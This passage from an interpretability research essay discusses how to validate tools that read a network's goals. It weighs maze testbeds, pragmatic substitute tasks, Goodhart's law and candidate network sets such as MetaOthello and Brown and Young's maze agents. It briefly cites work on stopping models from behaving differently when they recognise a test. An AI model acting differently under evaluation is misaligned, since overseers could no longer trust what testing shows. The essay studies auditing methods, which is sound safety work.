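Others would look first for a testbed where possible goals can be told apart. They assume that tools fail by picking the wrong goal from several that explain the same behaviour. They therefore favour mazes, where moving one object can show which goal the network is pursuing. The main weakness of this approach is that experimenters can separate only the goals they have thought of, and the mouse in the maze sometimes headed for neither the cheese nor the corner.

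A third group puts realism first, because they expect tools that work in the laboratory to fail on real models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's move from reverse-engineering networks to tasks on today's models that stand in for important safety problems. For example, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses how to stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. The eventual targets are highly capable future models, which nobody can study yet, so the researchers used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best substitutes available. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly urges researchers to work on problems that matter, not only on toy problems that show off a method.

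The usual objection to substitute tasks is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but warns that the more researchers optimise for a substitute task, the further it may drift from the problem it stands for. Toy problems have the same weakness. Realistic testbeds have a more specific problem, because researchers usually know least about the goals of the most realistic models and so may not notice when a tool is wrong.

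When testing whether a tool reads goals, independent ground truth and cases that distinguish goals from other things the tool might read should come first. Without them, a tool could score perfectly while reading the training reward, the agent's beliefs or nothing at all. Controls and blind scoring come next, partly because they take little effort and researchers can add them to any of the four settings. Interventions come third. They are the best way to show that a network uses what the tool has found, but the chess model's reaction to zeros shows how easily they can mislead when researchers try only one kind.

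Realistic training and similarity to real systems come last in this order because they determine how widely a good result applies, but can't make up for a test that never separated the candidate goals. Some tools still need to be tested on language models from the start, without first succeeding on toy networks. Activation oracles, for example, answer questions in words, so they need a language model and can't be tested on a maze network. For these tools, researchers need to build language-model testbeds with cases that separate the candidate goals, as Marks and colleagues did with the held-out biases.

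The order would change for a different purpose. A developer who only wants a warning that a model may behave badly doesn't need to know whether the cause is a goal or a habit, so realism and a low false-alarm rate would matter most.

### The same game with different rewards

Networks trained on the same game with different rewards would combine several of these properties. Researchers would know the exact state of the game, and each network would have acquired its goal through ordinary training. A tool that always gave the same answer would fail, and so would one that confused goals with beliefs, because the same maze contains the same objects whatever the agent's goal.

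Theory also favours this design. Amin and Singh showed why an observer needs several environments to determine an agent's reward. Conversely, *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an observer who knows an agent's goals must know how it behaves under several of them to fully determine its environment. Varying both the environment and the goal should therefore help separate what an agent believes from what it pursues.

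A few sets of networks come close. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the activations of models that had learned from either sparse or dense training signals. They treated sparse signals as a sign of goal-directedness, so their classifiers were meant to measure how goal-directed a model is rather than identify its goal.

*MetaOthello* (2026) trains transformers on several versions of Othello. In one version a move flips only the two outermost captured pieces, and in another it deletes captured pieces. These networks are useful for testing whether a tool can tell which rules a model is applying, but the players have the same goal in every version.

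Chess has a closer match in *Diversifying AI* (2023), which describes a version of AlphaZero that contains several players in one network. All of them earn reward for winning, and each also earns its own reward for placing its pieces differently from the others. The network was designed to play more creative chess, but researchers could also use it to compare players with partly different rewards on identical positions. A serious problem is that the network receives a label specifying the player with every position, so a tool could identify the player from the label without reading anything about a goal. The players also share the reward for winning, and the second reward may produce a style of play rather than a separate goal.

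The best match is the maze agents that Brown and Young trained to reach different objects, because they all share one type of network and one kind of maze. Every agent also chose between the same pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had been trained to reach. These choices are an independent check on a tool's reading of an agent's goal, and any pair may distinguish between two candidate goals. Brown and Young have also released code and data for reproducing the experiments.

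Brown and Young designed the experiment to predict goals from training histories, not to test goal-reading tools. To test such tools on these agents, researchers would give an auditor the networks without their training records and ask which object each agent will choose. They should compare the auditor's score with that of someone who has only the records.

Pairs of agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders would make especially good test cases. Brown and Young found that when two goals share a feature, reversing the order can significantly change what the agent ends up preferring. Both agents would have the same list of training goals, so a tool that correctly identifies their different preferences must be using information that isn't in the list.
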